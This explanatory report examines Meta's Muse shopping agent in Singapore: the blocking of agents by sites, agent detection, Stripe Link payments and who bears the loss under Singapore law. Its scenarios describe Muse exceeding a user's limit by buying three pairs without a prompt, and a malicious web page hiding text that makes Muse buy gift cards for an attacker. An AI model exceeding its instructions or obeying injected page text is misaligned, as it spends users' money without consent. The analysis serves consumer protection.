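The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges treated the assistant as a tool, not a person, so the user was the one accessing Amazon's servers. Perplexity had therefore probably not broken the CFAA. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10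 September.

The appeals court ruled only on "access" under the anti-hacking laws, on the facts before it. It did not decide that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon can also block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse.

The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, although Deutscher described it as dismissed. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. The company accused Perplexity in the complaint of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin noted that the complaint now relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

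The ruling moves some of the legal risk onto users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, she is also the one who breaks its terms by sending an agent. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked in comments added to McCarthy's analysis whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon is very unlikely to sue someone over a small purchase such as batteries, but it could close her account.

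Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. Comet works through the browser on the user's own computer, which sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so a computer that Meta controls contacts Amazon's computers. A court might still treat the user as the one contacting them, but Amazon would have a stronger argument that it is Meta.

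None of this binds a court in Singapore. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access an offence, and whether access is authorised depends on the consent of someone entitled to control that access. It is unclear how a Singapore court would apply this to a personal agent, but the question should rarely arise when a company has agreed to a connector.

### Blocks, bans and missing links

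Koh listed JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak, the American passenger railway, alongside Amazon as companies that actively block outside agents. The evidence is much stronger for JPMorgan than for Delta or Amtrak.

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents move money by using shared logins and reading information off the screen, which he called unsafe. The bank tries to block these methods, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of an Engadget article. Barnum also warned that customers who hand over their logins may be liable for what the agent does.

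JPMorgan already lets customers share account data with budgeting apps through intermediaries such as Plaid. A similar read-only link could let an agent check a balance but not transfer money. Blocking logins also doesn't stop Muse from paying a shop by card. The journalist who ended up with two hotel bookings had paid through a process involving Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank.

Other financial companies have taken similar positions. The broker Charles Schwab blocks agents from customer accounts for security reasons, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026), an adviser's summary of The Verge's reporting. In late November American Express told customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

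Delta told TechCrunch that it had no link for booking through outside agents, but did not confirm that it deliberately blocked any. Neely writes that Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets, though the missing link may just look like a block to users. For Amtrak and the car marketplace Cars.com, the only evidence is users' reports of new blocks.

Those users may have run into ordinary security checks. Websites sometimes mistake agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy a site's contents in bulk (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). A failed booking is therefore weak evidence of a company's policy on agents.

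eBay and Yelp have clearer rules. eBay's user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents". Radochia used Muse there only to search, not to buy. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data.

Walmart is the most welcoming of the large American retailers. It plans to let customers create a separate agent profile in their accounts, which would keep the agent's purchases apart from their own. If Walmart also lets customers limit what the profile can do, they could cap an agent's spending without sharing their main login. A separate record would also help when a customer disputes an order. Muse has still run into bot checks on Walmart's website, though Walmart says it did not design them to stop AI assistants.

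Meta replies to all these companies that turning away an agent means turning away the customer behind it. That argument is good for a small shop with many competitors but weaker for Amazon, because many of Amazon's customers will open its app themselves.

### How a website recognises an agent

A browser normally identifies itself in a line of text sent with each web page request, and Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves there as well. Many websites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors may read. AEI notes that Amazon has repeatedly updated its file to exclude AI agents. Both methods depend on voluntary compliance, since a program can use an ordinary browser's name and ignore the file.

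A site can also look for signs that are harder to disguise. Requests from a cloud machine often come from a data centre's network, whereas most shoppers use a home or mobile connection. Programs also differ in how they open an encrypted connection. Combining such signals is making it easy to tell agents apart, according to TinyFish's technology newsletter, *the structured surface*. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without Meta's help.

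These methods can also flag people. For example, someone using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another computer, may appear to be in a data centre. Neely warns that stricter checks could mean more "prove you are not a robot" screens for everyone.

"Know your agent" schemes, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, would replace this guesswork with proof of identity. Typically, the company behind an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs its requests with a matching secret key. A shop can then confirm that a request came from Meta's agent. A fuller scheme also proves that a particular customer authorised the agent, and for what. The registry that Tin Pei Ling proposed in Singapore's Parliament would have a similar purpose, and card companies are developing their own versions for payments.

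Better identification would let businesses admit, charge or refuse agents much more reliably, so it would not necessarily get Muse into more shops. TinyFish notes that the internet company Cloudflare already offers businesses all three choices. A shop could also confirm that a customer had authorised Muse without knowing whether Muse had understood her. A valid signature would not have stopped Muse from sending a buyer to the Toronto seller's home.

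Some websites are testing WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft that lets a site publish functions, such as search and checkout, for an agent to use directly. They include Expedia, Shopify and Booking.com, which has the same parent company as Agoda. If WebMCP spreads, Muse could use many more sites reliably without Meta negotiating a connector with each one. But it is still a trial in Google's Chrome browser, and the makers of Firefox and Safari have not committed to it.

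### Why did the Singapore partners agree?

Shopee, Lazada, Grab and Singapore Airlines do not appear to have published their reasons for working with Meta or the terms. But a connector addresses several of Amazon's complaints. The company offering the connector has agreed to take part and knows that the visitor is Muse. It can normally let the customer sign in without giving Meta her password, choose what Muse may see or do, and withdraw access later.

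Competition is probably another reason. Shopee and Lazada sell many of the same things, so if only one worked with Muse, the other could lose orders from people who shop through Muse. Singapore Airlines may hope for more direct bookings, because airlines commonly pay for sales made through travel agencies. People buy rides and meals often, so an agent that orders them from Grab by default could bring the company a lot of repeat business.

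Shopee and Lazada are partners, but they also sell advertising to merchants, so they could lose some of the same kind of income that Amazon is trying to protect. It is unclear whether Muse will have to show their sponsored products, or whether they will pay the fee that Zuckerberg plans to charge businesses for completed sales.

ShopBack and Agoda, the two partners with confirmed connectors, each keep control of the part of their business that earns them money. ShopBack still earns its commission through its tracking link, and Agoda, whose own AI assistant answers Muse, presumably still decides which hotels to offer and in what order. Shopee and Lazada would probably want similar control, for example by having their own search engines rank the products that Muse receives. The cheapest offer Muse finds through a connector may therefore not be the cheapest on the site.

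Connectors for the other six partners may have gone live without an announcement, and the quickest place to check is the connector screen in the Muse app. Until a company's connector appears there, Muse can try the company's website in its own browser. But a company that has agreed to a connector has not necessarily agreed to let Muse browse its site, and its security checks may block Muse.

### Banks in Singapore

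The policies of Singapore's three large local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, are less clear. Banks generally forbid customers to share their login details, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, tells account holders not to give them to third parties. A customer who types her banking password into Muse's browser may therefore be breaking her bank's rules.

She would also find it hard to have Muse do her banking without her. Singapore's banks have been replacing one-time passwords with digital tokens, which customers use to approve logins in the bank's app on their own phones. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so it normally cannot give that approval for her.

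SGFinDex, a public system, is a safer way to share financial information in Singapore. It lets people use Singpass, their national digital identity, to bring together data from participating banks and government agencies, and it cannot move money. Muse does not appear to be connected to it, and in November the government advised keeping personal agents away from banking accounts altogether. Muse doesn't need a bank login for most errands, because shops and airlines take cards.

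## How does Muse pay, and how is the payment authorised?

Muse pays mainly through Link, a digital wallet from the American payments company Stripe. The user approves an amount, and Link gives Muse a card number that works for one purchase. Link lists Singapore among the countries where it offers this service, although some of Stripe's guides still limit it to North America. There is no public explanation of how Muse pays inside Shopee, Lazada or Grab.

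### Buying a S$120 pair of shoes

Suppose a user has connected Muse to Link and asks Muse to buy size 38 running shoes. When she set up the connection, she gave Link her identification and card details and created a passkey, a secret key on her phone that she unlocks with her fingerprint or face.

Muse finds the shoes for S$120 including delivery, puts them in the cart and goes to the checkout. More than a million businesses accept Link, and Muse can pay them directly from her wallet, according to Stripe. At other shops it needs a single-use card.

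Muse may also have a separate payment method for shops that use Shopify's software. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, found it in the app's code on the day of the American launch. Two weeks later, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported an agreement between Meta and Shopify. It is unclear whether this method works in Singapore. Users can also decline all of these methods and pay on the shop's website themselves.

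If the shop has an ordinary card form, the purchase goes like this:

1. Muse sends Link a "spend request" with the total, the shop's name and web address, and a description of what it is buying and why. It can also list each item, the delivery charge and tax.
2. The user approves the request with her fingerprint or face. Link does not accept a password instead.
3. Link places a hold on her real card for S$120 and gives Muse a new card number.
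4. Muse enters that number at the checkout, and Link charges the final price to her real card.
5. The purchase appears in her Link app. Her card statement shows either the shop's name alone or "LINK*" followed by the name.

Stripe says Muse users approve the total in the chat, while Link requires a fingerprint or face scan for every agent purchase. Both can be true if the approval button in the chat opens Link's scan.

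Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe's launch post for the wallet, that Link can restrict the card to one shop, one currency and a maximum amount. In the sample request in Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, the card expires after twelve hours. Someone who stole the number after the purchase could not use it. If the shop adds S$8 for delivery at the last step, Muse has to ask the user to approve the new total of S$128.

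Link's FAQ gives two deadlines for approving a request, 30 minutes and 10 minutes. Stripe's guide supports the 30-minute figure. It also says that an agent's software stops waiting after 10 minutes by default, which may explain the shorter one. Either deadline is too short for a user who is asleep when Muse finds a cheap fare and asks to buy it.

Approval does not guarantee that the shop received an order. Link advises customers to check their Link activity and the shop's order history before approving a second request for the same purchase. A similar check might have saved the journalist in Santa Monica from a second hotel booking. Stripe also lets an agent label each request, so that a retry with the same label returns the original request instead of creating another. This only works if the agent identifies the request as a retry of the same purchase.

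### Is Link's agent wallet available in Singapore?

Link's agent payments are probably available in Singapore, but Stripe's pages conflict. Link's FAQ lists the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Stripe's developer pages *Link Agent Wallet* and *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* list agent payments as available only to customers in the US and Canada. One version of Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists only the US, with other countries to follow soon.

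These pages are undated, but they seem to describe the same service at different stages of its expansion. The FAQ includes all four countries that Muse had reached by the end of October, so Stripe may well have updated it for Muse. The sample request in the developers' guide is from June, before Muse was publicly available.

Some people in Singapore may still be unable to use the wallet. Eligibility depends on the country where a person created their Link account, and changing the address later makes no difference. Someone who signed up while living in London would need a new account. Link may also reject a card because of its brand, currency or issuing country, even if the card works in Link's normal checkout.

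A user can't use Link to pay a small seller who takes only PayNow, Singapore's system for instant bank transfers. She would have to pay from her own banking app.

### Paying inside Shopee, Lazada or Grab

Neither Meta nor these three companies appear to have explained how payment will work through their connectors. In the simplest arrangement, Muse would place the order in the user's account and the app would charge her saved card or wallet balance, without using Link. Her saved card would not have a S$120 limit, so she would depend much more on Meta's approval prompt. Alternatively, Muse could fill the cart and leave her to pay in the app, which would be slower but safer.

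FinWave Japan reports that ShopBack members buy directly from the shop, so Muse presumably pays at the shop's own checkout. In restaurants, Muse only explains how to use ShopBack Pay at the counter. Agoda does not appear to have explained which card it charges when Muse books a hotel.

Until these companies publish more, a user should check which payment method an approval prompt refers to. According to Koh, she can also give Muse read-only access to an account, which prevents it from buying anything there.

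### What happens when the bank wants confirmation?

Banks often ask customers to confirm an online card purchase with a one-time password or in the bank's app, using the card industry's 3D Secure system. A purchase through Link involves two cards, so the request can come at two points.

The user's bank may ask her to confirm the payment when Link places the hold on her real card, so she might have to confirm the purchase of the same pair of shoes twice, once for Link and once for her bank. Link pauses the spend request and sends her to a page where she can complete the bank's check. If she completes it, the request resumes automatically. If she doesn't, Muse has to start a new request.

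The shop may also ask for a 3D Secure check on the single-use card. Her bank did not issue that card, so the bank's app would probably have nothing for her to approve. Stripe lists a 3D Secure check among the obstacles that developers can report when an agent fails to complete a purchase, so these checks probably do sometimes block purchases.

There appears to be no published test of Muse with a DBS, OCBC or UOB card, or any statement from these banks about how they treat Link's charges. If Muse uses a card saved in a shopping app, the bank may also ask for confirmation, and Muse would have to wait for the user to respond. The user should answer the bank directly rather than paste the bank's code into the chat, because a code that Muse can use is no longer good evidence that a person agreed to the payment.

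### Does the record show which shoes she approved?

Link tells customers that they are approving only the proposed amount and are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. Her fingerprint therefore proves that she agreed to spend up to S$120, but it is much weaker evidence that she agreed to buy these shoes in size 38.

The spend request includes a description of at least 100 characters, which Muse writes. If a malicious web page misled Muse, the description could be wrong even though the amount was correct. Muse also supplies the shop's name and web address when it requests a single-use card. When Muse pays a Link shop directly, Link identifies the shop, so the shop's identity is harder to falsify.

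To show what she authorised, the user would need to compare the spend request with Muse's audit trail and the shop's order confirmation. Link cannot see the order details, and it warns that an agent may have given the shop a different email address from the one in her Link account, so the confirmation may not be where she expects it. If the request specified size 38 and the shop's order shows size 41, she has good evidence that Muse made a mistake. She has very little if the request mentioned only "running shoes", so it is worth rejecting a vague request, or at least taking a screenshot before approving it.

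The fingerprint is more useful against an attacker. Someone who took over her virtual machine, as NebuSec's researchers did in their demonstration, could send Link a request for S$120 but would still need her to approve it on her phone. A card saved in a shopping account might not have this protection.

### Mastercard's and Visa's systems

Card companies are building agent payments into their cards. On 4 March, Mastercard (2026) announced its first live purchase by an AI agent in Singapore, carried out with DBS and UOB. An agent from CardInfoLink, a payment technology company, booked a ride to Changi Airport through the transport company hoppa.

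The booking used Mastercard Agent Pay, which gives each agent its own token in place of the customer's card number. If Muse had such a token, the bank could tell Muse's purchases from the customer's own and could presumably cancel the token without replacing her card. Mastercard also records the customer's consent and has her confirm the purchase with a passkey.

That confirmation would be strong evidence that she approved this particular purchase if the passkey signature covered the shop, the price and the item. If it covered only the amount, it would leave the same gap as Link's. Mastercard did not explain which details the signature covered in the Changi booking.

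Visa began a test programme called Agentic Ready in Singapore on 30 April (Visa, 2026). Thirteen card issuers, including DBS, OCBC, UOB, HSBC and Trust Bank, are testing purchases by agents in a controlled environment. The programme builds on Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of agent payment tools that DBS had already piloted, including tokens, identity checks and spending controls. In its announcement, Visa does not specify what a bank would keep as proof that a customer had approved a specific purchase.

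Muse does not appear to use either system in Singapore. It could eventually do so through Link, which Hill wrote would soon support tokens made for agents. The customer's bank could then identify the agent from its own records, which would help in a dispute. At present, the bank may see little more than a charge labelled "LINK*".

### "Buy it if it's under S$300"

In all these examples, a person confirms each purchase. Alternatively, the customer can give a standing permission by setting a rule in advance, and the agent buys whatever fits it. *Agentic wallets explained* (Foo, 2026), a guide for Singapore published by the payments company Airwallex, describes wallets that work this way. Airwallex is developing its one-click checkout, Airi, into such a wallet.

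Link also advertises the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest", but according to its FAQ, each purchase requires a fingerprint or face scan. Hill described unattended purchases as a plan, so Link may have since introduced them for some agents. Muse users probably don't have this option for now, because Meta promises that Muse will always ask before it buys.

A standing permission would let the agent buy a fare that might sell out overnight, but it leaves weaker evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase. When a customer approves a single purchase, the record shows that she agreed after seeing the price and the shop. With a standing permission, the record shows an instruction that may be weeks old and a purchase that the agent considered a match. Monica Eaton, founder of Chargebacks911, a company that earns money from payment disputes, told ChannelX (2026)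 that she expects more disputes if agents buy things "quietly in the background". ChannelX gives a sensible list of the evidence such cases would need: what the customer allowed, what limits applied, what the agent did and when the customer heard about it.

Asking users to approve each purchase doesn't protect them if they stop reading the requests. PPC Land reports that Meta's designers tried to reduce this risk by making Muse stop for approval only before actions that are hard to undo.

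A standing permission fails when the rule allows something the customer did not want. "Running shoes under S$300" would permit a S$299 pair in the wrong size. If the limit applies to each purchase and not to the total, Muse could buy three such pairs for S$897 without breaking the rule. An attacker who had misled Muse would not need the customer's approval for a purchase under S$300. Link sets its own spending limits, which customers cannot raise, but it does not publish the amounts.

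A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The customer could allow Muse to buy one pair of a named model in size 38, from a named shop, for no more than S$120 including delivery, before 12 December. If the wallet enforced the limits on the shop, the total, the number of purchases and the date, a misled agent could do much less damage. The rule would also record what she wanted nearly as well as an approval at the checkout. Her bank could still ask her to confirm the purchase, and Muse would have to wait if she were asleep.

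## Who bears the loss when Muse makes a bad purchase?

In most cases the user probably bears the loss at first, because the shop can usually hold her to an order placed through her account. She can recover her money from the shop if it broke the contract, and perhaps from Meta if Muse ignored her instructions. Her claim against a bank or wallet provider is strongest when an attacker made the payment without her approving any part of it. No Singapore court appears to have ruled on a purchase by a consumer's AI agent, so this analysis relies on older rules.

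### Muse is a tool in the eyes of the law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and can make contracts for them. Muse is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to anything, own money or pay damages. When Muse buys shoes for a user, the contract is between the user and the shop, as if the user had ordered them through an ordinary app.

Under section 15 of Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract made through an automated system is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. The rule applies whether a program deals with a person or with another program, so an order that Muse places with a shop's checkout software can be binding. The rule does not settle what happens when the program does something its user never wanted.

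Section 16 lets people who make an input error, such as ordering ten tickets instead of one, withdraw the mistaken part of the order if the other side's automated system gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods. But the section only covers errors made by a "natural person", which excludes a mistake by Muse. If the user mistyped her own request, the approval prompt would normally have given her a chance to correct it.

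The user's contract with Meta is separate from her contract with the shop. The Singapore Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the country's leading case on automated trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and the court held that each trade was a contract between the buyer and the seller, while Quoine had a separate contract with each of them for use of its platform. By that reasoning, Meta is not a party to the sale of the shoes. If Muse chose badly, the user's complaint is about the service Meta agreed to provide.

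### The wrong shoes, after she approved them

Suppose the user wanted the S$120 running shoes in size 38 and received size 41. If the order was for size 38, the shop has broken the contract, because the Sale of Goods Act requires goods to match their description. There is little doubt that she can reject the shoes and get her money back, and Muse's involvement makes no difference.

If Muse ordered size 41 and the shop sent it, the shop has done what it promised. Singapore courts decide what people agreed by how their words and conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side, and the shop received an ordinary order for size 41. Singapore also has no general right to cancel an online purchase, whereas British and EU consumers usually have 14 days to do so. She depends on the shop's returns policy. Many shops would exchange unworn shoes, but she might get nothing back for a non-refundable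 flight on the wrong date.

Her chance of recovering the loss from Meta depends largely on what the approval prompt showed. If it showed size 41 and she missed it, Meta can fairly answer that it gave her the chance to stop the purchase. If it showed size 38 and Muse then ordered 41, she did nothing wrong. Link still holds her responsible when an agent buys a different product, so she would have to seek the money from Meta.

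A user who claims against Meta would probably have to show that it failed to use reasonable care in providing Muse. One wrong order is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a carefully built agent makes some mistakes and Meta warns users about them at registration. A user on the free plan may also have to show that she has an enforceable contract, because she paid nothing. The data she gives Meta might be enough to make the contract enforceable.

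If the shop refuses a return, she will probably have to pay it for the size 41 shoes. Whether she could recover the money from Meta is much less certain, because no court has decided how reliable a personal agent must be.

Link's purchase protections could spare her the legal argument. At the American launch, Meta described Muse as the first AI agent covered by these protections. They include free cover for damaged or lost items and price drops, returns without a fee, and a return guarantee, all on eligible purchases. The return guarantee is the most relevant to shoes in the wrong size. But Meta's announcement did not mention Singapore. Link lists Singapore among the countries where it supports agent payments, but that is only weak evidence that the protections apply there, because companies often offer purchase cover in fewer countries than the payment service itself. Unless Link confirms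 that a user in Singapore is covered, it is safer to assume she is not.

### Can Meta's terms leave her with the loss?

Coverage of the Singapore launch does not describe Muse's liability terms there, but the terms of Moltbook, Meta's social network for AI agents, already make users solely responsible for what their agents do, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Technology companies also commonly cap the damages they will pay and choose the country where customers must sue. It is worth checking Muse's terms for these clauses before connecting a means of payment.

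The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer regulator, examined Muse's terms before the British launch. Meta changed them to make them fairer after several weeks of talks, according to CMA (2026). The regulator wants such terms to contain no "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA did not identify the changed clauses. It is therefore unclear whether users in Singapore have the same terms.

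The Unfair Contract Terms Act is Singapore's main control on clauses that exclude or limit liability. If Meta uses its standard terms to exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for negligence or breach of contract, the clause works only if Meta can prove it is reasonable. For a cap on damages, the court also considers whether Meta has the resources to pay more and could have insured itself.

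Meta could probably enforce a clause telling users to check the details before they approve a purchase. It probably couldn't exclude liability for purchases that Muse made without asking, because that would defeat the main safeguard Meta advertises. Caps on liability are harder to predict. If Meta limited its liability to the last twelve months' fees, a subscriber paying S$22 a month could recover up to S$264, which covers the shoes but not a S$5,000 holiday. A free user could recover nothing, and Meta would find that much harder to defend.

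Section 27 should prevent Meta from avoiding the Act by choosing Californian law if the consumer lives in Singapore and signed up there. A clause sending disputes to a foreign court is a separate obstacle for the consumer, since Singapore courts often enforce such clauses.

The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act gives her another claim, for unfair practices such as misleading consumers or taking advantage of them with terms so harsh or one-sided that they are unconscionable. A consumer can sue for up to S$30,000, and the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore can seek a court order against a business that keeps using unfair practices. If Meta advertised that Muse always asks before buying but designed it to skip the prompt in some cases, she would have a good argument that the advertising misled her. A single malfunction would be a weaker basis.

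### Muse buys three pairs instead of one

Now suppose she told Muse to buy one pair for no more than S$300, but it bought three pairs for S$897 through a shopping account with a saved payment method, and no approval prompt appeared.

If a human agent had done this, the shop might have had no contract with her. An agent who exceeds his authority binds the person he acts for only if that person gave the shop reason to believe he had it. Muse cannot hold authority, so a court might treat the order as her own. The shop saw a normal order from her account and did not know about her private limit. Shopping sites' terms also commonly make customers responsible for orders from their accounts.

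The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for legislatures, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. Under an optional rule, the other party cannot rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. The user would probably still lose over three pairs of shoes, since families buy several pairs at once, but she might win if Muse had ordered 300. The model law does not bind Singapore's courts, but a judge could find its reasoning useful.

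Her claim against Meta is stronger here than in the wrong-size case, because Meta promises that Muse checks before it buys. Meta also told Axios that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. If she had set such a limit and Muse ignored it, the failure would be clear from the records. If she had typed the limit only in the chat, after granting a broad standing permission, Meta could reply, as it did over the keyboard sale in Toronto, that Muse did what she allowed.

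She would therefore probably have to pay the shop or return the extra pairs under its policy, then ask Meta to reimburse her. Meta should probably pay if Muse skipped a promised prompt, though this is only moderately certain. The courts have not decided whether the rules on an agent's authority apply, even by analogy, to software that exceeds its instructions.

### A malicious page makes Muse buy

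An attacker could hide text in a web page that makes Muse buy S$400 of gift cards and send him the codes. The government agencies' November advisory warned that this kind of attack could lead to unwanted purchases and fund transfers, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

If the shop planted the text, the user could cancel the sale because of the shop's fraud. An honest shop that delivered the gift cards would be in a much stronger position. The user could argue that the order was never hers, as she could if a thief had used her stolen password. The shop would reply that she chose the program that placed the order and that she gave it access to her account. No Singapore court has decided between these arguments.

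Payment rules may matter more than contract law here. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) E-Payments User Protection Guidelines set out who bears losses from unauthorised payments. SimplyGo's *Important Advisory on E-Payment User Protection Guidelines* (2024), a notice to users of a payment wallet, describes them as a common baseline of protection. The guidelines treat a payment as unauthorised if it took place without the knowledge and consent, express or implied, of someone entitled to use the account.

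If the user saw a request for S$400 and approved it with her fingerprint, the payment was almost certainly authorised, even if Muse had described the gift cards as shoes. She was misled into consenting, but the guidelines mainly protect people who did not consent at all.

A payment she never saw is harder to classify, but on balance, one that an attacker triggered without any prompt looks unauthorised. The wallet company could argue that she gave implied consent by connecting Muse to a wallet and letting it make some payments. But someone who lets an assistant order groceries has not agreed to buy gift cards for a stranger. OCBC's *E-payments user protection guidelines* describes account users as "persons" with authority to make payments from the account. Muse is not a person, so its own "consent" should not count.

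Under the guidelines, the customer still bears the loss if an account user's recklessness was the primary cause, as MariBank's *E-Payment User Protection Guidelines* explains. Recklessness includes deliberately ignoring the duties the guidelines place on customers, such as keeping passwords and similar codes secret.

How she gave Muse access therefore matters. If she gave Muse a banking password or one-time password, her bank could argue that she deliberately disclosed something she had to keep secret, and could cite the November advisory, which told people not to give agents passwords, one-time passwords or credit card details. If she used a connector that the wallet company itself offered, she revealed no secret and did what the company invited her to do. That would be hard to call reckless, although leaving a large balance in the wallet after a security warning might weaken her case.

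MariBank also notes that these liability rules do not apply to its credit, charge and debit cards. The rules could apply to a wallet balance inside an app such as Grab, but probably not to a purchase that Link charges to a card. For card purchases, the customer's agreement with her bank and the card network's rules usually determine who bears the loss. In 2018 the banking association's credit card code made cardholders fully liable for fraud or gross negligence, according to Insurance Business' *MAS releases safety guidelines for electronic payments*. The current wording may differ. Ordinary use of a wallet built for agents does not look like gross negligence, particularly since Link hides the real card number from Muse.

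The Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing, in force since December 2024, probably does not help. It requires banks and telecoms companies, but not Meta, to meet certain anti-scam duties and shares out losses when they fail. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023) describes the proposed order, in which the bank pays first if it breached its duties, then the telecoms company, and the customer pays only if both met theirs. The framework covers scams in which someone enters login details on a fake site, whereas a page that makes Muse buy gift cards takes no login details. The framework would be more likely to apply if Muse entered the user's login on a fake bank page, but it was designed for scams that deceive people.

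So the user probably pays for the gift cards if she approved the payment. If she didn't approve it and revealed no passwords or codes, the bank or wallet company probably pays. Both conclusions are less certain than those about the shoes. She could also claim against Meta for weak security, but one successful attack would not prove that Meta had been careless.

### A S$2,499 laptop for S$24.99

Sometimes the shop makes the mistake. If it lists a S$2,499 laptop at S$24.99 and Muse orders one, the shop will want to cancel.

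The shop can often refuse the order without relying on the law of mistake. Under section 14 of the Electronic Transactions Act, a price on a website open to everyone is normally an invitation to customers to make offers. Many shops' terms provide that the shop accepts an order only when it dispatches the goods. If the shop notices the wrong price before dispatch, it can refuse the order and refund the S$24.99.

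If the shop has already accepted the order, it must rely on the law of mistake to get out of the contract. The contract is void if the shop was mistaken about a term, such as the price, and the buyer actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the buyer should have known and behaved unconscionably. In 2005 the Court of Appeal released the online shop Digilandmall from orders for printers worth S$3,854 each, which it had listed at S$66, because the buyers had known the price was wrong.

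*Quoine* applied these rules to a sale in which nobody saw the price. B2C2, an English trading firm, used software to trade on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. Quoine estimated that this program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders. When the program stopped, few orders were left on the market.

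The exchange's software then treated two customers as unable to cover their loans, and bought Ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best available price. B2C2's program had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used a fallback of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, which Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written into it. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin in 13 trades for Ether worth about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

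The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim, with one judge dissenting. Because B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the majority looked at the knowledge of its programmer, Boonen. They considered what he knew from the time he programmed it until the trades took place, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. The trades would have been open to challenge if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and had acted to exploit this.

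Boonen had chosen the fallback price to keep the program running and had not thought anyone was likely to trade at it, so the contracts stood. Quoine also had no right to cancel under its own terms. It had posted a warning on its website that it might reverse trades at an "aberrant value", but the warning was not part of its contract with B2C2. A shop that wants to be able to cancel mispriced orders should put that right in the terms that customers accept when they buy.

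Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the trades be undone. He asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) contrasts this approach with the majority's use of traditional doctrine. Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that it did not matter to him when anyone noticed the error, which he compared with the one in *Digilandmall*. His test is easier to apply to programs because nobody has to work out what a programmer was thinking, but the majority's test gives traders more certainty that a completed deal will stand.

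Muse's approval prompt makes the laptop case simpler than *Quoine*. If the user sees S$24.99 and knows roughly what laptops cost, she is in much the same position as the printer buyers, and the shop can probably cancel. She would get her money back and lose only the bargain. If she were buying a machine part and didn't know its normal price, the shop would find it harder to cancel.

A purchase without a prompt would raise the question that *Quoine* left open. Muse's language model is not deterministic in the way that B2C2's program was, and Meta's engineers know nothing about a particular laptop, so examining what the programmers knew would achieve little. A court might consider the user's instructions instead. An instruction to "buy anything that looks like a pricing mistake" would count heavily against the user, while "find me a cheap laptop" would not. The court might also have to decide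 whether the user "knows" something that Muse recorded in its working but never showed her.

The same rules could hurt her when Muse sells for her. If it agreed to sell a S$2,000 camera for S$20, she would have to show that the buyer knew of the mistake or unfairly took advantage of it. A low but believable price would probably bind her.

### Getting the money back

The shop is usually the best place to start, because it can cancel an order before dispatch or accept a return without anyone proving who was at fault. Marketplaces also have their own refund procedures. Shopee, for example, generally holds the payment for a time before releasing it to the seller, so the buyer should complain before confirming that the order has arrived.

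If the shop refuses, she can ask her card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the card network's rules for problems such as fraud, duplicate charges, goods that never arrived and goods that differ from their description. The time limit is often about 120 days. A chargeback should work if the shop sent a size Muse didn't order, but not if Muse ordered the wrong size. If the payment was made with a single-use card, the shop charged a card issued by Link, so she may need Link to raise the dispute. If her bank rejects a complaint about an unauthorised payment, she can take it to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which handles consumers' disputes with financial companies.

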